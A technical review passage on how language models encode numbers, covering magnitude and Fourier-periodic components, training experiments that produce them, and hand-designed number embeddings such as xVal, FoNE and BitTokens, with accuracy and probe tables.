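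Causal evidence exists for addition, subtraction and comparison, but it comes from different models and methods. Zhou and colleagues removed long and short waves in turn from GPT-2 XL, but only for arithmetic with exact answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared six tasks in GPT-J but didn't remove size by itself. Hindupur and colleagues studied comparison in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which splits numbers into single digits, so their results may not carry over to GPT-2 XL or GPT-J. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* reports removing the strongest waves from small models, but the tasks were modular addition and subtraction, which both need exact answers.

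No study appears to have separately removed size and remainders from one model and measured the effect on both estimation and exact tasks. Such an experiment would look for what neuropsychologists call a double dissociation, in which removing size impairs comparison but not parity, and removing remainders impairs parity but not comparison. Finding only that removing remainders harms exact addition more than comparison would be weaker evidence, since exact addition may be easier to disrupt.

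Llama-3.1-8B would be a suitable model because it has number tokens and much of the work on circles already uses it. Researchers could fit its number vectors with a scale for size and a set of circles, then replace one part with its average over all numbers and keep the other. They would have to decide beforehand whether periods from 20 to 100 count as size or remainders, or remove those periods separately.

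Every task could use the same pairs of numbers. The tasks could be to determine which number is larger, whether their sum is above 100, whether the sum is even, and what the exact sum is. Removing either size or remainders should cause errors in the exact sum, but of different kinds. Without remainders, the answers should be close to the right one, and without size they should often end in the right digit, as in GPT-2 XL.

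A fair test would also control for how much each deletion changes the vector. Size accounts for most of the variation between number vectors, so deleting it might harm every task just because the change is larger. The researchers could compare each deletion with removing an equal amount of variation along random directions.

Researchers could also exchange parts between numbers, which gives more specific predictions. If the vector for 37 keeps its size but receives the remainders of 84, the model should answer 37 + 15 with 49 instead of 52, because 34 is the closest number to 37 that ends in 4. It should also call the number even, but still judge it smaller than 60. It is harder to predict whether the model would judge the number larger than 36. A model that relies on rough size should still slightly favour 37, while one that also uses the last digit should treat the number as 34 and choose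 36.

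## How training produces the two parts

A transformer starts with random weights, so its scale for size and its circles for remainders must both come from training. Researchers have mostly studied the remainders. They train models on text or on sums, change one condition at a time, and check the resulting number vectors. They know less about how size arises, and the most detailed explanation is a theory tested on months, years and places.

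### Sums learned from scratch

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on the sums they had used for fine-tuning, with ten times as many passes through the data. This model answered only 94.44% of the test questions correctly, compared with 99.74% for the fine-tuned model. Its token embeddings and the outputs of its last 15 layers had no spikes at short periods. All its answers were within 2 of the right one, and many of the wrong ones were off by one. The MLP of layer 40 alone determined its prediction, whereas the fine-tuned model had refined its answer over many layers.

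A model that stored only size would make errors like these, though it would have to represent size quite precisely. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 94.44% accuracy implies a standard deviation of about a quarter of a unit, whereas adding two positions on GPT-J's line gave an error of about 2.2. With enough training on a range of 521 numbers, a transformer can evidently add fairly well without remainders.

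The smaller GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, reached only 53.95% accuracy when it learned the sums from scratch. Zhou and colleagues then trained it again from random weights, except for the token embeddings, which they copied from the pre-trained GPT-2 and kept fixed. Accuracy rose to 100% with all five random seeds, and the model learned much faster.

The frozen embeddings probably helped GPT-2 both read tokens and score possible answers, since it uses the same table for both. But this experiment can't show that the periodic part made the difference, because pre-trained embeddings also hold other information about numbers. When Zhou and colleagues sorted GPT-2's number embeddings into clusters, the clusters reflected size as well as whether a number was a multiple of 10. A better control would have used frozen embeddings with the spikes removed. The embeddings did at least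 contain information about remainders, since Fu and colleagues later found that a linear probe could read the last digit from the embeddings of this same GPT-2 with a κ of 99.9%.

### Spikes from the frequency of numbers

Fu and colleagues varied the web text used to train their 300-million-parameter models, all with Llama 3's tokenizer, to find out which features of text produce the periodic part. They also examined existing models and found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every one, including non-transformer models and older methods such as GloVe and FastText, which learn a single vector per word.

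The frequencies of the number tokens in the text have the same spikes, probably because people favour round numbers. If numbers ending in 0 are more common than others by a fixed amount, the frequencies repeat every ten numbers, with equal power at periods 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2. If numbers ending in 5 also have a surplus half as large, periods 5 and 2.5 each have nine times the power of any of the other three.

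Training favors storing these frequencies in a model's number vectors. The models that Fu and colleagues trained use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a common number's vector needs to give that number a higher logit on average.

Researchers tested what a model can learn from frequency alone by replacing every number in the training text with one drawn at random, preserving only how common each number is overall. A transformer trained on this text could learn nothing about 108 except its frequency. Its embeddings still had the spikes, but a linear probe could not recover any remainder from them. A spike in a model's embeddings may therefore reflect only that people use round numbers more often.

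### What makes the last digit readable

The same transformer, trained on the original text, had readable last digits. Fu and colleagues kept the model and the optimizer fixed and removed other kinds of information from the training:

- They restricted attention to segments with at most one, two or eight number tokens, so that the model could connect a number with the words near it but not with numbers in other segments.
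- They cut the text into windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens, instead of the usual 1,024.
- They kept all the words but replaced the numbers in each text with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. Sequences such as 1, 2, 3 survived, but the numbers no longer had anything to do with the words around them.

The table shows how well a linear probe could then read the last digit from the token embeddings. The accuracies follow from κ.

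| Training text | κ for the last digit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 86.9% |
| At most eight numbers per segment | 77.2% | 79.5% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0% | 74.8% |
| At most two numbers per segment | 53.0% | 57.7% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7% | 56.5% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4% | 52.7% |
| One number per segment | 45.0% | 50.5% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6% | 46.5% |
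| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8% | 35.9% |
| Numbers drawn at random | chance | about 10% |

Words alone carry a lot of information about the last digit. With one number per segment, the model never saw two numbers together, yet the probe got half of the last digits right. Fu and colleagues don't identify the words responsible, but ordinal endings are one candidate in English, because "st" follows 21 and 31 while "nd" follows 22 and 32. Other numbers help too, as the results for segments with two and eight numbers show. A model would learn which numbers follow one another from lists, page ranges and dates.

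These figures do not measure how much words and numbers each contribute. A segment with only one number is also short, so some of the drop from 85.4% to 45.0% may come from the lost context. The segments also split up longer numbers such as 1995, which Llama 3's tokenizer divides into 199 and 5. Swapping numbers between texts removes information but also creates false associations that the model has to learn to ignore.

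On the original text, κ was 96.1% for parity, 63.5% for the remainder after division by 5 and 34.9% for the remainder after division by 4. The probe did worse on the remainder after division by 5 than on the last digit, which is surprising because the last digit determines that remainder. This can happen because numbers ending in 2 and 7 have the same remainder but sit at opposite points on the period-10 circle, so a weighted sum that is high for one is low for the other. A linear probe for this remainder therefore has to rely on waves of period 5 and 2.5, while a probe for the last digit can use all the waves.

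Probes for the remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance in the 300-million-parameter models, but did better in some larger models. For division by 3, κ was at chance in both sizes of GPT-2 that Fu and colleagues probed, 34% in Llama-3.2-1B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B and almost 100% in Llama-3-8B. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 was clearly above chance. Larger models usually also train on more text, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data. A model may also have no use for such a remainder when it adds. Arora and colleagues found no neurons that track division by 3 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is closely related to Llama-3-8B.

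During training on text, the Fourier power and the probe's accuracy rose together smoothly from the start. By contrast, small transformers that learn modular addition often memorize their training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, begin to solve new ones. Researchers call this grokking.

Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned two of their models on sums of six- and nine-digit numbers. The model trained on the original text improved much faster than the one trained with random numbers. The first model's readable remainders may be the reason, but the second model had also been unable to learn anything else about numbers from text, including which ones are large.

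### Architecture and optimizer

The next experiments used the same text but changed the model or the optimizer, the rule that uses a model's errors to update its weights. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and two recurrent networks, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, which read the text in order and update a running memory with a mostly linear rule. The optimizers were AdamW, the long-standing default, and Muon, an alternative from 2024. All three models had nearly the same Fourier spectrum with either optimizer, but the κ for the last digit varied.

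| Model | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4% | 72.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8% | 69.7% |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7% | 80.1% |

Neither optimizer is better for every model, and the differences between them are small compared with the LSTM's failure. Its last digits were unreadable despite its strong spikes, and cutting it from 12 layers to 4 did not help. Adding residual connections, like those in a transformer, raised κ from chance to 85% for parity and 39% for the last digit. The condition number of the variation within classes fell from 8,569 to 1,048.

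The LSTM and the other models were not closely matched. The LSTM had about 101 million parameters outside the embedding table, while the others had 185 to 189 million, and it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. The test with residual connections is more convincing because it compares the LSTM with and without them. Fu and colleagues do not explain why these connections help.

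### A second route through long sums

A model can also learn readable remainders without training on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers on addition alone, starting from random weights and using two random seeds for each optimizer.

In sums of numbers with up to nine digits, the tokenizer splits long numbers into blocks of three digits. For 415,293,708 + 204,612,495, the model has to produce the blocks 619, 906 and 203. The last block comes from 708 + 495 = 1,203, of which the model must write only 203 and carry the 1. Each block of the answer is

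c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

where a and b are the matching blocks of the two numbers, and the carry is 0 or 1. The blocks therefore wrap around at 1,000. Circles suit this task because 1,203 and 203 share a point on every circle whose period divides 1,000, so a model that adds angles does not have to subtract 1,000. On a number line, 1,203 and 203 are far apart.

With both optimizers, the models developed sharp spikes, and linear probes read the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

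The researchers then used sums whose answers were at most 999. Every number fits in one token and no answer wraps around, so the sums would be correct whether numbers wrapped at 1,000, at 1,111 or not at all. There are only about 500,000 such sums, and the models saw each one roughly a thousand times. With Muon, the embeddings had spikes at periods unrelated to 2, 5 and 10. With AdamW, one model memorized the training sums and later learned to solve new ones, while the other never did. Accuracy on remainders stayed near chance in every model.

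The single-token result could explain why the copy of GPT-2 XL trained from scratch had no spikes. Each of its answers was a single token, so it never had to wrap a sum around.

Another experiment separated the effect of the tokenizer from the effect of number length. On the same six-digit sums, a model whose tokenizer used blocks of three digits learned the periodic code, but a model whose tokenizer had single tokens for most six-digit numbers did not. However, the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens, so each token's vector gets far less training, which could also have kept the code from forming.

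Fu and colleagues argue that the need to work modulo 1,000 raises the Fourier power at period 1,000 and its harmonics, and therefore at every period that divides 1,000. This step is weak because, with 1,000 number tokens, every wave in the spectrum completes a whole number of cycles, so period 1,000 and its harmonics account for all the power except the average. A wave with 7 cycles wraps around at 1,000 just as well as the period-10 wave, which has 100. The need to wrap explains why a model would use waves, but not why it prefers periods 2, 5 and 10.

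### Sums in base 10, 15 and 16

A likely reason for that preference is the base in which people write numbers. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit sums in three bases. In base 10, probes perfectly recovered the remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

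The researchers explain this with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the principle behind residue number systems. Because 2 and 5 have no common factor, a model can split addition of last digits in base 10 into two smaller problems, one using remainders after division by 2 and the other using remainders after division by 5. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way. For example, 8 + 11 is 19, which is one fifteen and 4 ones, so its last digit in base 15 is 4. Divided by 3, 8 and 11 both leave 2, and 2 + 2 is 4, which leaves 1 when divided by 3 again. Divided by 5, they leave 3 and 1, which add up to 4. The only digit from 0 to 14 that leaves 1 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5 is 4.

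Base 16 has no such split because any two divisors of 16 greater than 1 share a factor of 2. But the theorem does not fully explain why the base-16 model learned no remainders. A model could still work out whether a base-16 sum is odd or even from the parity of the two numbers, which would halve the number of possible answers. Fu and colleagues write that this model "learns no better than random guessing", which could refer to the probes or to the sums. If the model never learned to add, its lack of remainders is weak evidence about base 16.

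The experiment with base 15 is stronger evidence, because the model learned division by 3, which the 300-million-parameter models trained on web text had not. The periods 2, 5 and 10 are therefore not built into transformers, and the base determines which periods a model learns from sums. Most numbers in web text are in base 10, so training on it would push models towards periods 2, 5 and 10. It is unknown whether large models get their remainders mostly from the words around numbers or also from arithmetic in their training text.

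### Slow waves from words that appear together

All the probes in these experiments tested for remainders, so the experiments do not show how a model learns size. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, propose a mechanism that could explain it. They start from word2vec and similar methods, which learn a vector for each word only from which words appear near one another. For two words i and j, such a method tries to make the product of their vectors match

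M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i·P_j))

where P_ij is the probability that the two words appear close together, and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of each word. M_ij is positive for pairs that appear together more often than chance, such as June and July.

Suppose that for the twelve months M_ij depends only on how many months apart the two are. Shifting every month by one then leaves the table of M_ij unchanged. A wave shifted this way is still a wave with the same period. Karkada and colleagues prove that, in this case, each principal component of the vectors is a sine or cosine wave over the calendar. The sines and cosines come in pairs of equal strength, and each pair forms a circle.

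The strength of each wave depends on how quickly M_ij falls with distance. If it falls exponentially, as exp(−d/σ) for a distance d, the power of a wave is

λ = 2σ / (1 + σ²k²)

where k is the wave's frequency. Slow waves are therefore the strongest, and among fast waves, ten times the frequency means about a hundredth of the power.

A number line does not wrap around. Karkada and colleagues show that its components are still waves, and that the strongest completes between half a cycle and one cycle over the whole range. Its value therefore increases over most of the range and gives a rough size. If their model were fit to the numbers 0 to 999, with σ equal to half the range, the strongest wave would have about 19,000 times as much power as the wave with period 10. The spectrum would fall smoothly, without a spike at period 10, so the vectors would encode rough size but not the last digit.

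The theory also explains how a model could encode size without a straight line. A linear probe can combine slow waves into a nearly straight scale, and the error shrinks as the probe uses more of them. Karkada and colleagues confirmed this for the years 1900 to 2020 by training probes on half of the years and testing them on the rest. The theory fits the success of the sine-wave probe that Štefánik and colleagues trained without a linear term.

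### Evidence from years, and from numbers

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on vectors trained on English Wikipedia and on the internal vectors of Gemma 2 2B. As predicted, the months formed a circle, the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, and the main components for the US states varied slowly across the map. In the Wikipedia vectors, the curve of years has kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss the wars that those years break the rule that only distance matters.

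The pattern also depends on how often the words in question appear with other words. When the researchers removed all pairs of months from the statistics, the months still formed a circle, because words such as "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than with others. Words connected with large or small amounts might support a scale for numbers in the same way, though nobody appears to have tested this.

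Karkada and colleagues mention number lines as a case their theory covers, but they did not test the theory on ordinary numbers. The words "one" to "seventeen" appear only as a control, to show that words unrelated to the seasons cannot restore the circle of months. Years are written as numerals but behave as dates, since 1914 appears near 1918 because of a war, not because the numbers are similar in size.

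Gemma 2's vectors for years also have a pattern that the theory leaves out. Years with the same last digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar vectors, which the researchers attribute to the model's single-digit tokens. This repeating pattern is added to a smooth one, much like the two parts of a number's vector.

Fu and colleagues came closest to testing the theory on numbers when they trained word2vec and a similar method on the same text as their language models. Both methods learn only from which tokens appear together, as the theory assumes. Their number vectors had spikes at 2, 5 and 10, and the κ for the last digit was 29.3% for word2vec and 27.1% for the other method. Neither result should have occurred if the chance of two numbers appearing together only fell smoothly with the distance between them.

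The theory could accommodate these results, because its proof for sequences that wrap around allows the frequency with which two items appear together to depend on distance in any way. Suppose numbers 10 apart appear together more often than numbers 9 or 11 apart, as lists such as 10, 20, 30 would suggest. The wave of period 10 would then be stronger than its neighbours, and its sine and cosine would form a circle. Both parts of a number's vector could then come from the same statistic. The overall decline in frequency with distance would produce size, and the peaks at multiples of 10 would produce the last digit. Counting how often each pair of numbers from 0 to 999 appears together in a large body of text would be enough to test this.

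Such a count would also show whether the difference between two numbers is the right measure of distance. If co-occurrence depended on their ratio instead, the logarithmic spacing in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* would follow more naturally, but the numbers would be unevenly spaced along the scale and the exact formulas would no longer apply. Karkada and colleagues expect slow patterns to dominate even with uneven spacing, as they did for the US states, so the result could still be a magnitude component, but a compressed one.

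## Number embeddings designed by hand

A model that learns its number vectors from text picks up size, remainders and much else at once, so it is hard to tell what each part is good for. Some researchers design the vectors by hand so that they can include size without remainders, or remainders without size. xVal (2023) encodes only size. FoNE (2025) encodes only remainders, as positions on circles, and a 2026 encoder includes both.

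### xVal: a number as a multiple of one vector

*xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023) replaces every number in a text with the same placeholder token and multiplies that token's learned vector u by the number's value. The vectors for 108 and 109 are 108·u and 109·u, so all numbers lie on a straight line. To produce a number, the model outputs a single value, and training minimizes the squared difference between it and the correct value.

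Large values cause a problem because transformers contain normalization layers, which rescale every vector to a standard length. If the vector were only 108·u, this would erase the 108. In practice the vector also contains other information, such as the token's position. Suppose that this other part is as long as u and at right angles to it. After rescaling, the share of the vector along u is

x / √(1 + x²)

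This value is 0.9999563 for 107 and 0.9999571 for 108, so the two numbers are almost indistinguishable. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* that xVal therefore has to map all its inputs to the range from −5 to 5.

Dividing by 200 would fit the numbers up to 1,000 into that range. Then 107 and 108 become 0.535 and 0.54, and their shares after rescaling are 0.472 and 0.475. But the shares for 998 and 999 differ by only 0.00004, and a wider range of numbers would make the gaps between neighbours even smaller.

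Golkar and colleagues also describe a version with several learned vectors, each weighted by tanh(x·10^i) for a different whole number i. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each vector responds to a different order of magnitude. With i from −2 to 2, the weights for 108 are 0.793 and four values very close to 1. This extends the range, but the embedding still encodes only size.

Size alone works well when the answer varies smoothly. Golkar and colleagues trained models from scratch to predict temperatures at weather stations, and the model using xVal had a slightly lower error than the best of four using text encodings, after about half the training time. They also tested models on inferring properties of simulated planetary orbits. For orbit sizes missing from the training data, xVal's error was about 25 times smaller than the best text encoding's. With most of the text encodings,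 models never predicted a value that had not appeared for that property in training.

Text encoding did better than xVal when the answer was one of a few values that occurred in training. An encoding with a token for every three digits recovered the simulation's time step without error, while xVal's answers were slightly off.

### FoNE: one circle for each digit

The Fourier spikes that Zhou and colleagues had found in GPT-2 XL's embeddings led to the opposite design. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, give each number a cosine and a sine for every power of ten:

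φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

For whole numbers of up to three digits, the periods are 10, 100 and 1,000, which gives six values. The table shows them for 108.

| Period | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 288° | 0.309 | −0.951 | 8 |
| 100 | 28.8° | 0.876 | 0.482 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 38.9° | 0.778 | 0.628 | 108 |

Each angle determines one remainder, and the three remainders together give the digits 1, 0 and 8. For decimals, the designer adds circles with periods of 1, 0.1 and so on. FoNE fills the remaining entries of the vector with zeros and adds the result to the learned vector of a placeholder token. A cosine and sine pair always has length 1, so every number's code has the same length and normalization loses no information.

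To write a number, the model uses two entries of its last hidden vector for each digit. The decoder compares each pair with the ten points for 0 to 9 on a circle of period 10 and picks the digit whose point gives the largest dot product. The output for a digit therefore differs from the input, and the network has to learn to convert one to the other. For example, 108 sits at 28.8 degrees on the input circle of period 100, which is closer to the output point for 1, at 36 degrees, than to the point for 0, the correct tens digit.

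FoNE can represent rough size with its longest period, though it has no separate term for size. On the circle of period 1,000, the angle grows by 0.36 degrees with each number, so it gives a rough scale for numbers up to 999. Consecutive numbers are only 0.006 apart on this circle, which is why Zhou and colleagues also use short periods.

They trained transformers from random weights on arithmetic, using different number encodings. The addition problems used six-digit numbers with three digits after the decimal point, and the subtraction problems used five-digit whole numbers.

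| Encoding | Decimal addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.56% |
| One token per digit | 99.85% | 99.71% | 81.21% |
| Llama 3.2's tokenizer | 97.94% | 91.66% | 8.05% |
| xVal | 0.44% | 3.41% | 0% |

Zhou and colleagues report perfect accuracy on three-digit multiplication, so the last column probably shows four-digit multiplication, where products have up to eight digits. The bottom row is the clearest sign that size alone is not enough for exact arithmetic. However, xVal also outputs each answer as a single value, which the researchers then round, so some of the failure could come from the output method rather than the number vectors.

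FoNE reached 99% accuracy on decimal addition with 6,400 training examples, 64 times fewer than the models with digit or subword tokens needed. In the ICLR 2026 version of the paper, Zhou, Fu and colleagues report that a FoNE model with 38 million parameters, trained from scratch, outperformed a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on addition, subtraction and multiplication. Llama has about a billion parameters, but it had also learned much besides arithmetic.

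Zhou and colleagues also tested circles with different periods. Circles based on 2, 5 and 10 did no better than circles based on 10 alone, but both were at or near 100% accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether the extra circles help a model that makes more errors, as the researchers believe. Circles based only on 5 failed almost completely because they cannot distinguish 2 from 7. A model that gets every digit right except for this ambiguity, and guesses between the two possible digits, would get a six-digit answer right 1 time in 64, or 1.6%. The measured accuracies were 1.52% on decimal addition and 1.55% on integer addition.

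A simpler design stores the digits directly, so that 567 becomes the list 5, 6, 7. It reached at most 99.3% accuracy on decimal addition after 100 passes through the data, while FoNE exceeded that after six. Normalization is again a likely cause of the lower accuracy, since it makes 888 and 999 nearly identical.

### Nine requirements and a binary code

Kreitner and colleagues set out what a single-token code should do:

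1. Every number takes one token.
2. Every value has exactly one code, which converts back to that value.
3. The arrangement of the codes reflects the order of the numbers and the distances between them.
4. The code covers the required range of sizes and precisions.
5. Normalization does not destroy information.
6. The code stays accurate when the network computes with low-precision values.
7. The code varies smoothly with the number.
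8. A decoder can recover the number despite noise.
9. A network can learn arithmetic on the codes.

By their assessment, xVal meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 7, but its narrow range prevents it from meeting 4, 6 and 9. FoNE meets requirements 1 through 8 but not 9, because representing numbers on circles suits addition but not multiplication.

Their argument includes a lower bound on the number of components in any exact code. If each component can take P distinguishable values, k components can distinguish at most P^k numbers, so a code for M numbers needs at least log_P M components. An 8-bit component has 256 possible values, so a code for every whole number from 0 to 999 needs two components, and a code for every whole number below 10^15 needs at least seven. xVal fills hundreds of components, but they are all multiples of the same value, and extra copies improve precision only slowly.

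This supports spreading a number over several components, but ordinary digits would satisfy the count as well as size and remainders do.

Kreitner and colleagues use the count to argue that a network must read many circles of both factors to calculate any circle of a product. This is overstated for whole numbers. The last digit of 15 × 93 depends only on 5 and 3, so one circle per factor is enough. The argument is more convincing for decimals and long periods. They also tried putting the logarithm of a number on the circles, which turns multiplication into a rotation but leaves no simple rule for addition. Their attempts to give a model both codes and let it select between them failed.

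Their own design, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits that computers normally use to store decimals. In binary, 108 is 1.1011 × 2⁶. The first bit is 0 for a positive number. The next 11 bits hold the exponent plus 1,023, which is 1,029, or 10000000101. The last 52 bits are 1011 followed by 48 zeros. The vector has a 1 for each 1 bit and a −1 for each 0 bit. It then has the same code for 1/108, which helps with division.

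BitTokens also separates rough size from exact value. The exponent places 108 between 64 and 128, and the last 52 bits give its exact value. But no fixed entry gives a remainder. The bit that shows whether a whole number is odd is the sixth of those 52 for 108 and the third for 9.

The researchers trained models with 117 million parameters on six number tasks and web text together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. In the interval task, the model had to identify which of several ranges contained a number. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

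| Encoding | Interval | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitTokens | 100% | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| One token per digit | 99.2% | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Up to three digits per token | 99.3% | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
| FoNE | 99.7% | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| xVal | 32.4% | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |

FoNE did much worse at addition here than in its creators' own test, probably because this test covered a wider range of numbers and more tasks. Its result on the interval task suggests that circles can encode size well enough for comparison without a separate size term. xVal encodes only size, yet it did little better on the interval task than guessing, which would be right about 24% of the time. The numbers in a question often had the same first few digits, and the researchers had used a logarithm to compress 29 powers of ten into the range from −5 to 5, so a size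 code had to be precise to compare them.

The advantage of BitTokens also depends on the order of training problems. The models were all trained on easy problems first, then harder ones. Without this schedule, the share of correct digits before the first error in multiplication fell from 99.1% to 38.5% for BitTokens and from 89.3% to 48.4% for single-digit tokens, so BitTokens did worse than single-digit tokens.

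### Size and circles together, and longer numbers

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, combine both parts in one encoder:

num(x) = W·φ(x) + MLP(log₁₀(|x| + 1)) + e_sign(x)

Here φ(x) contains FoNE's cosines and sines of |x| for the periods 10⁻³ to 10¹², and W is a learned matrix. The MLP converts the logarithm into a vector, and e_sign is a learned vector for the number's sign. For 108, the MLP's input is 2.037, and the circles of period 10, 100 and 1,000 have the values in the FoNE table. The circles with periods of 1 or less are at zero degrees for every whole number. The code for −108 differs only in the sign vector.

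In their larger models, Barman and colleagues add this vector to the ordinary token embeddings and let the model write its answer as text. During training, extra objectives push the hidden vectors to encode digits, carries and the length of the answer. In small models, they replace the numbers with the new vectors and use a separate decoder for digits. They compare both methods with ordinary fine-tuning on text, but not with versions of the encoder that lack only the logarithm or only the circles, so we can't tell from their results which term helps. Comparing FoNE with xVal comes closer to separating the effects of the two terms, although these methods also differ in how they produce answers.

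The table shows accuracy on sums whose numbers are no longer than those in training, one or two digits longer, or three or four digits longer. Lucie-7B is an open model with 7 billion parameters.

| Model and longest training numbers | Method | Training lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 6 digits | Text only | 30.2% | 0% | 0% |
| | Encoder and digit decoder | 99.5% | 58.3% | 1.4% |
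| Llama-3.2-1B, 15 digits | Text only | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| | Text and encoder | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 20 digits | Text only | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| | Text and encoder | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Lucie-7B, 30 digits | Text only | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | Text and encoder | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The new vectors helped every model, but accuracy still collapsed within four digits of the training length. The limited range of the circles can explain part of this. If the longest period is 10¹², no circle distinguishes the digits above the twelfth place, so only the logarithm and the text tokens can represent them. But this doesn't explain why GPT-2 small's accuracy also collapsed, since its numbers had at most ten digits.

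Another likely reason is that training numbers cover only a small part of the long circles. On the circle of period 10⁹, all the numbers below a million lie within an arc of 0.36 degrees, while nine-digit numbers spread over most of the circle. The rotation rule holds everywhere on the circle, but training on such a small arc does little to teach a network the rule for the rest.

To see what the models represent, Barman and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-3.2-1B after fine-tuning it on sums. They used numbers from 0 to 999 and probed the vector at the position where the answer begins.

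| Probe target | Text only | Text and encoder | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit of the first number | 87.0% | 99.6% | 10% |
| Last digit of the second number | 98.1% | 99.8% | 10% |
| Parity of the sum | 62.5% | 100% | 50% |
| Last digit of the sum | 12.7% | 84.8% | 10% |
| Last two digits of the sum | 1.4% | 9.6% | 1% |

With text alone, a probe can read the last digit of each number but can barely read the last digit of their sum. Yet this model answered 94.4% of sums correctly at the lengths it was trained on, so it must either compute the digit while writing the answer or represent it in a form that the probe misses. By contrast, Feucht and colleagues could read the remainders of the sum in the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

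The encoder and the extra training objectives made the sum's last digit much easier to read, but the model still got almost every sum wrong when the numbers were three or four digits longer than those in training. Barman and colleagues conclude that better access to numerical information is not enough for a model to extend addition to longer numbers. However, the probes tested numbers of at most three digits, and the failures began at 16 digits. The researchers acknowledge that their probes cannot fully separate a failure to represent long numbers from a failure to add them.

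Marking each digit's position helped more on the longest sums. Abacus embeddings mark which column a digit belongs to, so a model can line up units with units and tens with tens. With a version of this method, Qwen3-0.6B got 34.2% of the sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training, compared with 10.4% with the encoder. Zhou and colleagues combined FoNE with Abacus embeddings in an eight-layer transformer trained on numbers of up to 10 digits. On sums with up to 50 digits, the combination was consistently more accurate than Abacus alone.
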